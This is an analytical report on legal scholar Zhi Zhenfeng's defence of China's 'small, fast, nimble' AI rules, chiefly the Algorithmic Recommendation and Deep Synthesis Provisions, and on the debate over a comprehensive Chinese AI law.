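# Zhi Zhenfeng's views on China's algorithm recommendation and deep synthesis regulations

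## Who is Zhi Zhenfeng, and what do the two regulations require?

Zhi Zhenfeng (支振锋) is a Chinese legal scholar who writes on internet and artificial intelligence (AI) law. Zhi is a research fellow at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) in Beijing, and chief editor of a blue book, a type of expert report, on the rule of law in cyberspace. Legal Daily lists both posts in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* ("Give encouraging innovation and supporting development a prominent place"), a 3 July 2026 interview with Zhi and Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school. The newspaper also says Zhi receives the State Council's special allowance, a stipend the central government pays to distinguished specialists. Zhi had some connection with the institute by December 2013, when the journal *Global Law Review* held a conference there that Zhi reported on in *打造“高起点、高品位、高品格、高品质”的法学研究学术平台*.

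CASS is the Chinese state's national academy for the social sciences and humanities. It reports directly to the State Council, China's cabinet, and advises the party and government on policy and legislation, but it cannot make or enforce law. Zhi is therefore a scholar within the state's research system whose opinions do not bind regulators.

In the interview, Zhi said China is first trying out separate rules for different uses of AI and will write a single AI law once the conditions for it exist. This report covers two of those rules. The Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions, in force since 1 March 2022, govern the algorithms that choose, rank and distribute what people see online. The Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force since 10 January 2023, govern "deep synthesis", the regulation's term for using deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to make or alter text, images, sound,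 video or virtual scenes. Both regulations are instruments for controlling information and public opinion, but they also protect individuals, and the earlier one contains specific protections for consumers and platform workers.

### What a departmental rule can do

Chinese legislation ranks in descending order from the Constitution to laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules. The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes laws, and the President promulgates them. The State Council makes administrative regulations, and the Premier signs them. China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) describes both procedures. One or more ministries or agencies issue departmental rules, which the heads of those bodies sign. The two AI regulations are departmental rules, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator,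 led the work on both.

The lower rank means a shorter adoption process. A bill before the Standing Committee goes through committee review, normally at least 30 days of public comment, and a vote that needs a majority of the whole membership. For the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions, the CAC published a draft on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September, according to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021). The CAC's executive meeting adopted the final text on 16 November. Three other agencies agreed to it, and the four issued it together on 31 December, about four months after the draft was published. It took effect on 1 March 2022 without a vote in the legislature.

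But the agencies are more limited in what these rules can contain. The *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules (Revised in 2017)* (LexisNexis China, 2017) bar a departmental rule from cutting people's rights or adding to their duties without a basis in a law, an administrative regulation, or a decision or order of the State Council. This is why the opening article of each AI regulation cites the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and an older administrative regulation on internet information services. Zhi describes the same layers in the interview. The Civil Code and the Criminal Law provide the general framework, the cybersecurity and data laws provide a more specific one, and departmental rules deal with particular applications.

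The rank of departmental rule limits fines most. The State Council's *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), a notice on applying the Administrative Penalties Law, lets a departmental rule create a fine only where no law or administrative regulation exists and the need is urgent. The fine is capped at 100,000 yuan, roughly 14,000 US dollars. The cap rises to 200,000 yuan where the conduct affects life, health or financial safety and has done harm, and anything higher needs the State Council's approval. The fine also may not exceed what laws and administrative regulations set for similar conduct. If a law already provides for a fine, the rule must stay within the law's range. The State Council's guidance, *国务院关于进一步规范和监督罚款设定与实施的指导意见* (2024), added that a departmental rule may not create a fine for conduct that a law punishes without one.

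The notice is dated 15 November 2021, one day before the CAC adopted the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions. The Provisions' top fine is 100,000 yuan, the most a rule of this rank can ordinarily impose. Under the notice, such fines are provisional. After some time, an agency that wants to keep one and sees a need for higher legal rank should ask for a law or an administrative regulation. In 2026 Zhi made a similar proposal for algorithm filing, which requires certain providers to report their algorithms to the regulator. Zhi called for moving filing, transparency and safety assessment to a higher legal rank in due course, to give these systems more authority and make them easier to enforce.

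### The Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions

Four bodies issued the algorithm recommendation regulation, according to the official Chinese text, the CAC's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021): the CAC itself, the State Administration for Market Regulation, and the ministries in charge of public security and of industry and information technology. The CAC coordinates, and the others act within their own fields.

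"Recommendation" is a misleadingly narrow word for what the regulation covers. Article 2 names five types of algorithm used to provide information to users:

- algorithms that generate or synthesise content;
- algorithms that push personalised content;
- algorithms that rank and select;
- algorithms that filter search results;
- algorithms that dispatch work or make decisions.

The regulation therefore covers short-video feeds, lists of trending topics, search engines and the software that assigns orders to delivery riders. The regulation's list of algorithm types is open-ended, so it can also cover types it does not name.

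Articles 16 and 17 give ordinary users their main rights, according to DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). A provider must clearly tell users that it uses recommendation algorithms and publish their basic principles, purpose and main workings. It must offer either an option that does not rely on users' personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off, and it must stop them immediately when a user does so. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags used to target them, such as an inferred interest in football. If an algorithm has a major effect on a user's rights and interests, the provider must give an explanation and bear responsibility under the law. Article 8 forbids models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

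Separate articles cover minors, older people, workers and consumers. Providers must develop modes suitable for minors, and may not push content that could lead them to imitate dangerous acts or pick up bad habits, or use recommendations to get them addicted to the internet. For older people, providers must take account of everyday needs such as travel, medical care and shopping, and watch for online fraud. Platforms that dispatch work must protect workers' pay and rest, and must set up and improve the algorithms that allocate orders, calculate pay, set working time and decide rewards and penalties. Sellers may not use algorithms to give consumers unreasonably different prices or other terms based on their preferences and buying habits.

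These duties are real but loosely defined. The article on workers, for instance, sets no maximum working time or pay formula. Its effect in practice depends on labour law and on how officials interpret it.

The content duties are at least as prominent, and they come first in the text. Providers must uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", official phrases for material in line with the values the party promotes. Article 11 requires them to actively present such material on front pages and in trending searches, selected topics, ranked lists and pop-up windows. They must keep databases of features for recognising unlawful and harmful information. When they find unlawful information, they must stop its transmission, prevent its spread, keep records and report to the authorities. They may not use keywords for unlawful or harmful content as user tags. They must also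 label any unlabelled synthetic content they find before it spreads further.

News faces tighter limits. A provider needs a licence to offer a news service, and may not generate fake news or carry news from outlets outside the range the state has set. Article 14 also bars providers from using algorithms to hide information, over-recommend it or manipulate trending lists to influence public opinion or evade supervision. Read with Article 11, which requires companies to steer opinion towards official values, Article 14 stops them from steering it for their own ends.

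Some of these provisions entered the text only after the public comments. Graham Webster, who summarised the changes for DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, lists three additions: the article on news, the article on older people and a ban on anti-competitive uses of algorithms. He also notes that the final version dropped the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags". It kept the ban on unreasonable differences in price, but that ban protects people as buyers, so it is narrower than a rule against discriminatory profiling.

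The fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan covers only some of these duties: those on internal management systems, addictive models, user tags, manipulated lists, disclosure, the off switch, complaint channels and filing. It applies only where no law or administrative regulation already sets a penalty. Officials first issue a warning or public criticism and order the provider to correct the breach. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they impose the fine and also order it to suspend information updates. The suspension would probably hurt a large platform far more than the fine. A provider that uses false material to obtain a filing can face the same fine.

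The regulation sets no fine for breaches of its articles on minors, older people, workers and consumers. Under Article 32, those cases are handled according to other laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules. The same applies to the duties to promote mainstream values, hold a news licence and remove unlawful information, so the lack of a fine doesn't show that the agencies cared less about workers than about content. Still, a delivery company whose algorithm puts too much pressure on its riders risks only the penalties in labour law or some other instrument, while a company that hides the option to turn off its recommendations can be fined under the regulation itself.

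### The Deep Synthesis Provisions

The CAC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security issued the second regulation on 25 November 2022. The official Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), does not list the market regulator, which co-signed the first regulation, as an issuer, and it has no articles on prices or platform work.

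Article 23 defines deep synthesis broadly. It lists technologies for generating or editing text, voices, other sound such as music, faces and bodies in images and video, other features of images and video, and digital characters or virtual scenes. These include face-swapping, question-and-answer dialogue and changing the style of a text. The regulation therefore covers much more than "deepfakes", the realistic fake videos of real people that the public tends to associate with the technology.

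Duties depend on a party's role. A *service provider* is an organisation or person that offers a deep synthesis service, such as the company behind a face-swapping app. A *technical supporter* gives such a provider technical support, for example by licensing a voice-cloning model to the app. A *user* is any person or organisation that uses the service to make, copy, publish or transmit information, such as a newspaper that illustrates its articles with generated pictures. Service providers have most of the duties, and technical supporters share those on training data, safety checks and filing. Users may not use the tools to make or spread prohibited information or fake news. App stores must check an app's security assessment and filing, and may have to refuse or remove the app.

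Deep synthesis providers must verify users' identities before letting them publish, so anonymous publishing through such a service is unlawful in China. Article 9 of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), in AGORA's English version, allows verification by mobile phone number, identity card number, an organisation's registration code or the state's online identity service. The provider must also review, by machine or by hand, what users enter and what the service produces, which makes the company a first censor. It must keep logs, report unlawful or harmful material, and act against the user responsible, up to closing the account. If someone has used the service to spread false information, the provider must also take steps to refute it.

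If a tool can edit people's faces or voices, its provider and technical supporter must prompt users to notify the person being edited and obtain their separate consent. They do not have to collect the consent themselves or check that the user has it. They must carry out a security assessment, or have a professional body do it, if the tool generates or edits faces, voices or other biometric information. The same applies to tools that generate or edit non-biometric items or scenes that might touch on national security, the nation's image or the public interest.

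Marking works on two levels. Under Article 16 the provider must attach a technical mark that does not interfere with use to all content that its users generate or edit. Such a mark can be invisible to viewers, and together with the stored logs it helps to trace a file back to its source. Article 17 adds a visible label, in a reasonable place on the content, where a service might confuse or mislead the public. It names these services:

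- dialogue or writing tools that imitate a natural person;
- synthetic or imitated voices, and edits that significantly change a speaker's identity;
- generated, swapped or manipulated faces and manipulated body movements;
- realistic immersive scenes;
- any other service that generates content or significantly alters it.

The last item is so broad that the test is, in effect, whether the public might be misled. For everything else, the provider only has to offer a labelling function and tell users about it. Nobody may use technical means to delete, alter or hide either kind of mark.

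Labels protect viewers from fraud and also help the authorities keep fabricated news from circulating. The second purpose is explicit in the deep synthesis regulation. Article 4 requires providers to keep to the correct political direction and the correct orientation of public opinion, and Article 6 prohibits using deep synthesis to harm the image of the nation, among other activities. The filing duty reflects the same concern, since it applies to providers whose services have "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization". In the Chinese text, Article 19 refers these providers to the procedure in the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions, but the English version omits this cross-reference.

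The later regulation, on deep synthesis, sets out penalties in less detail than the earlier one. Article 22 contains no fine of its own. Breaches are punished under existing laws and administrative regulations, more heavily where the consequences are serious, while crimes and public-order offences are left to the police and the criminal law. A provider that omits a required label can therefore be fined only if a higher-level law or regulation already sets a fine for that conduct. Under Article 21, authorities that find a relatively large risk to information security can also require a provider or technical supporter to suspend updates, new user registrations or other services until it has dealt with the problem.

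## Why does Zhi favour separate rules first and a single AI law later?

Zhi treats regulations like these two as an early stage in a longer programme of lawmaking. In the July 2026 interview with Legal Daily, Zhi defended passing sector-specific legislation first and a comprehensive AI law later as the order that fits China's circumstances.

The occasion was two legislative plans that the State Council and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress published on 11 May 2026. The State Council's plan calls for faster work on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI, and on separate legislation for the most important uses of AI and for what AI systems have in common, such as data, computing power and algorithms. The Standing Committee's plan calls on the relevant bodies to proceed with research and drafting, but leaves the review of any bill to be scheduled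 as circumstances permit. China had therefore committed to preparing a comprehensive law, but not to passing one by any particular date.

This account of Zhi's reasoning relies on a statement Zhi made four and a half years after the CAC and its partners issued the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions. Zhi was judging rules already in force. The statement does not show what Zhi thought in 2021 or 2022, or whether Zhi has changed position since.

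### The reasons for starting small

Zhi's strategy is to legislate first where the need is urgent or the matter is ripe, and to keep improving the rules afterwards. Zhi said the departmental rules on recommendation, generative AI and deep synthesis had dealt promptly with new and prominent problems, and that the same strategy had solved the misuse of facial recognition. In China, such rules are called "small, fast, nimble" (小快灵) legislation, meaning short texts that agencies pass quickly to deal with one problem.

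Urgency may justify a rule before anyone understands the technology well, whereas a problem is ripe for regulation only once it is well understood. A lawmaker who may act on either ground has a lot of freedom, so the strategy excludes little except a broad statute on matters that are neither urgent nor ripe.

Zhi gave three reasons for the path. The first was that China has built up a good deal of experience with short rules, and that they have responded effectively to practical problems in the industry. The interview contains no case, figure or comparison to support this. The first regulation took about four months from published draft to final text, which shows that it was made quickly but not that it was effective. The claim also needs qualifying, because Zhi wants algorithm filing and safety assessment to carry more authority and work better in practice, and so presumably thinks they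 fall short on both counts now.

Zhi also favours separate rules because they can be more precise. AI's uses and the industries that adopt it vary widely, so separate rules can fit each case more closely, whereas a comprehensive law would end up as empty principles. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, makes a related point. It criticises calls for early, strict and all-round regulation because they treat AI as uniform and overlook differences in capability, setting and stage of development. It proposes its own remedy, which is to match regulation to a system's capability and judgement to the task.

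The argument from precision is plausible in general, but it fits the two regulations only loosely. They are narrower than a general AI law would be, but neither is limited to one industry. Both divide AI by what the software does, so the earlier one applies to both search engines and delivery work. Some of their duties are also imprecise. The article on platform workers, for example, sets no limit on hours.

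Zhi's remaining reason is that court cases, local legislation and experimental rules can give national lawmakers experience to draw on later. There is a good deal of evidence on this point, most of it from 2026.

### What courts and local trials can teach

Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local laws on promoting the AI industry in 2022. In October 2026, the news weekly *Liaowang* (瞭望) reported a second, much larger wave in *AI立法地方探路*. Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had bills in first review, Guangzhou's was heading for its third review, and Hangzhou and Guangdong province had put drafts out for public comment.

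Some of these bills would test duties that the national rules leave vague. The Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions require an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on a user's rights and interests, but do not specify the fields where this is likely. Jiangsu's draft lists fields, including public administration, health care, finance and justice, in which affected people could ask for an explanation they can understand. Hangzhou's bill would target employers who use AI as a pretext for malicious layoffs or for avoiding their duties under labour law. The Nanjing and Hangzhou bills would also allow regulatory sandboxes, which are limited trials of new technology whose risks are still unclear.

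Shenzhen already has the kind of experience Zhi has in mind, and a national drafter could use it. The city's 2022 law requires the government to publish lists of settings in which AI could be used. When the city's legislature inspected how the law was working, it found a tendency to publish these lists and then neglect to put the AI into practice. It recommended changes, which the city included in later policy.

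*Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar movement from local experiments to national standards in self-driving vehicles and financial AI. Courts also contribute. Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, says in Cao's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (2026) that rulings in AI cases help the authorities understand the technology and its risks, and provide a foundation for later legislation.

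Zhang Yi, a member of China's top political advisory body, was more doubtful in the same article. Courts have ruled on rights in a person's voice and on copyright infringement through generative AI, but Zhang considers it unsettled whether those rulings can serve as general rules. A judgment decides one dispute on its facts, so lawmakers still have to work out how widely it applies.

A harder limit on local trials is that cities must work within existing national laws and departmental rules and cannot rewrite them. The scholars and local drafters who spoke to *Liaowang* said that national law must settle who is responsible for AI, what rights citizens have, how governance works across regions, and how China takes part in making international rules. They also wanted national rules on intellectual property in training data and in what AI generates. Liability and intellectual property are among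 the gaps Zhi most wants filled, and waiting for more local experience will do little to fill them.

The local bills also give some reason to doubt Zhi's worry about empty principles. They combine model safety assessment, ethics review, algorithm filing and content labelling in single texts, and sort AI uses by risk so that stricter duties fall on the more dangerous ones. A comprehensive law might avoid vagueness in roughly the same way. But most of these texts were still drafts in October 2026, so their results were not yet known.

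### What lawmakers would need to know first

Asked when China should pass a comprehensive AI law, Zhi gave no date but said lawmakers first need three kinds of knowledge. They must understand the underlying patterns in how AI develops and changes. They must know how people and industries use it, because only then can they decide what the law should regulate and how strictly. They must also have a firm grasp of existing AI rules and regulatory practice.

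Some of these conditions are harder to meet than others. Regulators have applied the recommendation rules since March 2022, so they have had time to build up knowledge of existing practice. Each local trial and court case adds to knowledge of how AI is used, though new uses keep appearing. The inner patterns of AI's development are harder to understand, and because the technology changes so fast, lawmakers may never feel that they understand them well enough. Zhi did not say in the interview how much knowledge would be enough, so a strict reading of the condition could put off a law for good. He probably did not mean it so strictly, since he had just welcomed the two legislative plans as a sign that China was advancing "high-quality" AI legislation.

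Yao Xu has argued for similar patience. Southern People Weekly's *Yao Xu* (May 2026) observes that the wider effects of many new things take perhaps ten years to show, and so argues for regulating AI iteratively, in small, fast steps.

### What Zhi would legislate in the meantime

Zhi's immediate advice was to use existing law to the full and to fill the most important gaps within the framework of separate legislation. For the next three to five years Zhi listed four priorities:

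- rules on the flow of data, algorithms and computing power, including the lawful use of training data, data ownership, trading and the sharing of proceeds;
- stronger systems of algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment, raised in due course to a higher legal rank;
- clear lines of responsibility between developers, providers and users, with better remedies for people whose rights are infringed;
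- a link between Chinese AI law and global governance, with practical measures to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

Zhi considered data the most urgent of these, as the field where rules are scarcest and their absence holds the industry back most. Throughout the interview, the obstacles Zhi wanted removed were obstacles to development. Zhi said legislation should give a prominent place to encouraging innovation, with state support for research, regulatory sandboxes and tolerance for honest mistakes. Zhi also asked for strict limits on collecting and using personal information, and for protection against algorithmic discrimination in employment and services.

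Data ownership and liability come up in almost every use of AI, rather than being particular uses like face-swapping or news feeds. Zhi's method can still accommodate these issues if separate laws may deal with shared elements, such as data, as well as with applications, which is how the State Council's plan is divided. Sector-specific legislation, as Zhi practises it, therefore has to include laws that cut across sectors, each covering something that a comprehensive law would otherwise contain.

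The proposal on filing does not specify whether the filing duty should be set by a law or an administrative regulation. Either would free the duty from the 100,000-yuan ceiling on fines, and neither would have to wait for a comprehensive statute. The English version can obscure this. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) describes raising the existing filing rules from "administrative regulations", a rank they have not reached. The Chinese word is 规章, which includes departmental rules.

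The English excerpts also merge Zhi's answers with those of Dai Xin, the other interviewee. They open with Dai's view that China built up a toolkit by regulating social media, online games and e-commerce, then move directly to Zhi's view that separate rules should come first and a single law later, as if the two were one argument. In the Chinese original, Dai praised the toolkit and called the resulting approach efficient and well adapted to fast-changing technology, but did not say when a comprehensive law should come.

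Zhi and Dai both think China's regulatory experience is an asset, want room for trial and error as long as a minimum level of safety is met, and want China to take part in international rule-making. But Zhi would focus new legislation on filling particular gaps, while Dai would focus it on a top-level framework with two layers. One layer would direct everyone in the industry to key social values and rights, and the other would settle who decides which matters and by what procedure. Dai never called this a comprehensive law, and may have meant only that any new statute should be built this way. Still, a framework that covers the whole industry is hard to assemble from rules for single uses, so Dai is closer to Zhi's critics on this point.

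### The case for a law now

Scholars, some of them at Zhi's own academy, had been drafting comprehensive AI laws for three years by the time Zhi gave the interview. A CASS research group published a model AI law in August 2023. DigiChina's *Translation: Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023) provides it in English. By the following year there was a second version, along with a rival draft by other scholars. In their introduction to *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a symposium by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024), the journal's editors called faster AI legislation the mainstream academic view but noted that its aims, structure and specific rules remained in dispute. Zhejiang University added its own proposal in October 2026. None of these texts has legal force. Zhi never denied that people could draft such a law; the dispute is about whether they know enough to draft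 a good one.

Wang Yi, an editor and legal scholar at the CASS Institute of Law, where Zhi also works, makes the case against scattered rules in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026), an article on trust as the purpose of AI law. The article appeared two months before the interview and does not mention Zhi. Wang grants that separate rules respond quickly to problems with a particular technology, but argues that they overlap in scope, define the same concepts differently and contradict one another, while leaving some matters unregulated. In Wang's view, a dedicated law would combine the scattered provisions. Companies could plan around stable duties, the public would know its rights, and officials would have one standard to enforce, with less room to enforce it selectively.

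The two regulations are an example of the overlap, since a service that writes text with AI falls under both. The regulations share one filing procedure, but the provider still has to read two sets of duties with different penalty clauses.

Zhi agrees that the current rules have gaps, lists several and wants them filled. On duplication and clashing definitions, Zhi says only in general terms that China will keep improving its rules and making them more systematic. Zhi's main response to these criticisms is the warning about empty principles, that a law broad enough to cover all of AI would contain too little detail on any part of it.

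Wang Yi has a fairly good reply to that warning. The law should set minimum rules that are abstract and lasting, such as bans on algorithmic discrimination and data abuse and basic standards for explanation and liability, and authorise regulators to write and update the details. A law that tried to cover every technical detail would soon be out of date and might stifle innovation. Duties would vary with risk and setting. Patients would be entitled to a specific explanation of the reasons behind a hospital diagnostic system's output, while a shopping site would need to describe only the basic logic of its recommendations. This design combines a general law with precise rules, so lawmakers would largely avoid having to choose between them. Zhang Linghan (2024), in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?*, likewise favours a law of general principles that lawmakers improve in steps.

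But Zhi's warning still partly holds. The purpose clause that Wang Yi proposes would have the law build a "trustworthy" order for applying AI, and its effect would depend on how officials later interpret that word. If the substance is left to implementing rules, China would still regulate AI mainly through such rules, as it does now. The law would add common definitions, a clear allocation of responsibility and a higher legal rank for the basic duties, which is a real gain but a smaller one than the phrase "comprehensive law" suggests.

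Zhi and Wang Yi disagree more deeply about how lawmakers should respond to uncertainty. Wang Yi accepts that nobody can yet tell which AI problems need law and which will disappear as the technology develops. Zhi could share this premise, but concludes that lawmakers should learn more before they write a comprehensive law. Wang Yi holds that uncertainty has become normal, so a law has to give people stable expectations despite it. Zhi's first condition is weak here because it assumes that AI's patterns of development will at some point stay stable long enough to be understood.

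Zhi did not invent the "small, fast, nimble" approach, and others also defend it. According to Wang Yi's survey of the debate, the scholar Zhou Hanhua proposed in 2024 that low-ranking rules of this sort provide the system first.

Li Shuguang, dean of Tianjin University's law school, called for faster work on a basic AI law because the technology itself is changing. In a speech on 20 September 2026, reported by Chen Bin (2026) in *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题*, Li said that AI was changing from a mere tool for processing information into a system that acts in the world. As AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, take part in markets, they unsettle property rights, trading, platform liability and the way courts establish facts. Li also wanted rules on how agents are identified, authorised, recorded and controlled.

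Separate rules are a poor fit for AI agents. An agent that finds a product, negotiates the price and pays for it carries out several regulated activities in one task, and a rule for each activity covers only part of what happened. Zhi's interview predates the speech and does not discuss agents. The priority on dividing responsibility between developers, providers and users would address part of the problem, since it concerns who is responsible for harm, but it would not by itself produce the identity and logging requirements that Li has in mind. Zhi could propose a short rule on agents, which would be consistent with the method and might well come sooner than a basic law.

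Officials have been moving towards a comprehensive law without giving up separate ones. IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reports that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, promised on 31 July 2026 to speed up the AI law. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head there, said the government would sum up China's experience of governing AI and accelerate "basic, comprehensive" legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang said it would also speed up laws on data, computing power, algorithms and key uses. Drawing on experience first is in line with Zhi's reasoning, but working on both kinds of law at once departs from Zhi's order, in which separate rules come first. Wang also did not claim that the government already has the knowledge Zhi asks for.

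## Were the rules early, and did each build on the last?

Zhi credits China's separate AI rules with dealing promptly with new problems, and wants lawmakers to keep improving them. Other defenders call the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions the first regulation of their kind in the world. Zhi did not make that claim in the July 2026 interview with Legal Daily. Zhi called China's experience of AI legislation "advanced", which is a judgement of its quality rather than a claim that China was first.

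### What was first, and what was not

On 3 March 2022, two days after the algorithm recommendation regulation took effect, the CAC called it "the first of its kind in the world" in *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a commentary on the legal principles behind it. *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), by Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, also describes it as the world's first dedicated regulation of recommendation systems. The CAC was praising its own work, but Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, broadly agrees. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, calls China the first country to implement detailed, binding regulations on some of the most common uses of AI.

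| Rule | Signed or issued | Took effect | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and California deepfake laws | June and October 2019 | September 2019 and January 2020 | Election deepfakes; in California also sexual ones |
| China's online audio and video rules | November 2019 | January 2020 | Labels on false audio and video made with deep learning |
| Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | Recommendation, ranking, search, dispatch and generation |
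| EU Digital Services Act | 19 October 2022 | August 2023 for the largest platforms, February 2024 for others | Online platforms in general, including their recommendation systems |
| Deep Synthesis Provisions | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | AI-made or AI-altered text, sound, images and scenes |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | August 2024, with duties applying in stages | AI in general |

China's regulation of recommendation algorithms bound companies about a year and a half before the equivalent EU duties reached even the largest platforms. But Europe had started earlier. The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020 and the AI Act in April 2021, and the CAC published its first draft in August 2021. Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, reports that Chinese policy analysts had hoped to learn from the AI Act, but the EU moved too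 slowly. They went ahead without a foreign model and regarded being first as an added difficulty.

Several of the regulation's duties also predated it. A 2019 EU regulation on platforms and their business users had required marketplaces and search engines to disclose the main factors behind their rankings since July 2020. In China, the E-Commerce Law had required sellers who personalise search results to offer an unpersonalised option since January 2019, and the Personal Information Protection Law gave people a similar choice over targeted information and marketing in November 2021. A commentary by Xiong Jie, which CSIS translated as *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, bases the "world first" claim in its headline on the option to turn recommendations off, which is the weakest ground for it. The new step was to put such duties into one national regulation on recommendation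 algorithms, together with a filing system and protections for people whose work an algorithm assigns.

Neither the CAC's commentary nor Zhang's article calls the Deep Synthesis Provisions a world first, and the claim would be hard to defend. Texas and California had passed their laws three years earlier, though for narrow purposes. China's own 2019 rules already banned fake news made with deep learning and required conspicuous labels on false audio and video. The CAC's 2022 provisions covered more types of media and more companies.

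Liu Zhong and Li Weimin (2026), in *2026全球AI立法大变局*, credit the EU with the first comprehensive AI law, the 2024 AI Act. This is compatible with China having been early with rules for particular uses of AI.

### How long the rules were in the making

The first regulation was finalized four months after its draft was published, but Sheehan traces its origins to December 2016, when Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told a business magazine that his news app Toutiao was neutral and needed no editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, soon published an editorial rebutting him. In September 2017 its website ran three articles in three days against recommendation algorithms, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but Toutiao let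 software choose which stories to feature, based on each reader's interests instead of the party's priorities.

Deepfakes came to officials' attention in February 2019, when an internet user put one actress's face on another in a television clip. A face-swapping app, Zao, topped Apple's Chinese app store that August. The CAC's audio and video rules followed in November. Sheehan considers them "likely a slapdash response" to the outcry over Zao. They were vague about which applications they covered and how to label content. Rules on online content followed in December. These required platforms to promote approved material, adjust their trending lists by hand, and respect users' "right to make selections", but did not explain what that right meant.

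Zhi's word "promptly" describes these stopgaps better than it describes the two regulations Zhi praised. The recommendation regulation came more than four years after the September 2017 articles, and the deep synthesis regulation came almost four years after the face-swap clip.

The CAC used part of that time to learn. In early 2019 it asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee, which drafted a pledge for companies, wrote technical requirements for recommendation systems and collected examples of deepfake software. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee put both technologies on its list of subjects for regulation. CAC staff then drafted the texts with outside help. Sheehan writes that officials may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation and ask some of them to draft parts of it. A draft goes to other CAC bureaus, then to other ministries, then to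 the public, and then back to the ministries.

People outside the CAC changed the content of the rules. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how the algorithms of two delivery companies pushed riders to run red lights. Advisers who worked on the recommendation regulation told Sheehan that its protections for workers were a response to the article and the anger it caused. He thinks the market regulator probably asked for the ban on anti-competitive uses. The term "deep synthesis" came from Tencent, whose research institute proposed it in May 2020 as a neutral alternative to "deepfake". This may have partly backfired on Tencent, because officials adopted the wider definition along with the milder name.

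### One app under five regulations

Following a single product makes it easier to check whether later rules improved on earlier ones. Suppose a company runs an app with a chatbot and a camera tool that swaps users' faces into film clips.

From March 2022 the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions covered both recommending and generating content, because their list of algorithms includes those that generate content. A company had to file its algorithms if its app could influence public opinion. But the Provisions covered generated content only thinly. In *虚拟数字人系列之六* (2022), the law firm Han Kun counted three existing sets of rules on such technology, all in general terms. If an app used someone's face, that person could sue under the Civil Code, but the Provisions did not require the app to raise the question of consent.

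The Deep Synthesis Provisions closed that gap in January 2023. They reused the filing procedure from the first regulation. The 2019 rules had required a visible label only on sound and video, and the provisions extended it to the chatbot's answers if they might mislead the public. The new duties included the consent prompt, a security assessment for the face tool and a technical mark on everything the app generates. A firm that supplied the underlying model now had duties too.

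The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services followed, published on 13 July 2023 and in force from 15 August (Latham & Watkins, *中国人工智能监管新规*, 2023). They explicitly reuse both earlier regulations. Article 12 requires providers to label pictures and video under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, and Article 17 requires those that can influence public opinion to file their algorithms under the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions. The consultancy Asia Growth Partners notes that later rules requiring algorithm filing all refer back to the 2022 regulation.

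The new requirements covered how companies build their models. The company behind the app now had to get its training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and guard against discrimination in its data and algorithms. According to Sheehan, CAC officials had concluded that the deep synthesis rules were insufficient because the drafters had deepfakes in mind. Labels are a reasonable answer to fake videos but do little about a chatbot that gives false information. The deep synthesis rules also covered only services provided over the internet, so they did not apply to generators that ran offline. The 2023 measures removed that limit by covering services offered to the public in mainland China.

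The measures left a gap on copyright claims over training data. Zeng Lin, a lawyer quoted in Procuratorial Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), points out that they are only a departmental rule, so a court can use them to judge how much care a company should have taken but cannot decide a copyright claim directly on them. Closing this gap would take changes to the Copyright Law, judicial interpretations or guiding cases, rather than another short rule of the same rank.

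The labelling measures, in force since September 2025, made a duty from the 2022 Deep Synthesis Provisions more exact. The provisions had required a technical mark but did not specify its form. The app must now write a hidden label into each file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the content, and add visible labels in set forms. The measures also require platforms that distribute content to check for these labels. These checks matter for the face-swap clips, which do most of their harm after a user posts them elsewhere.

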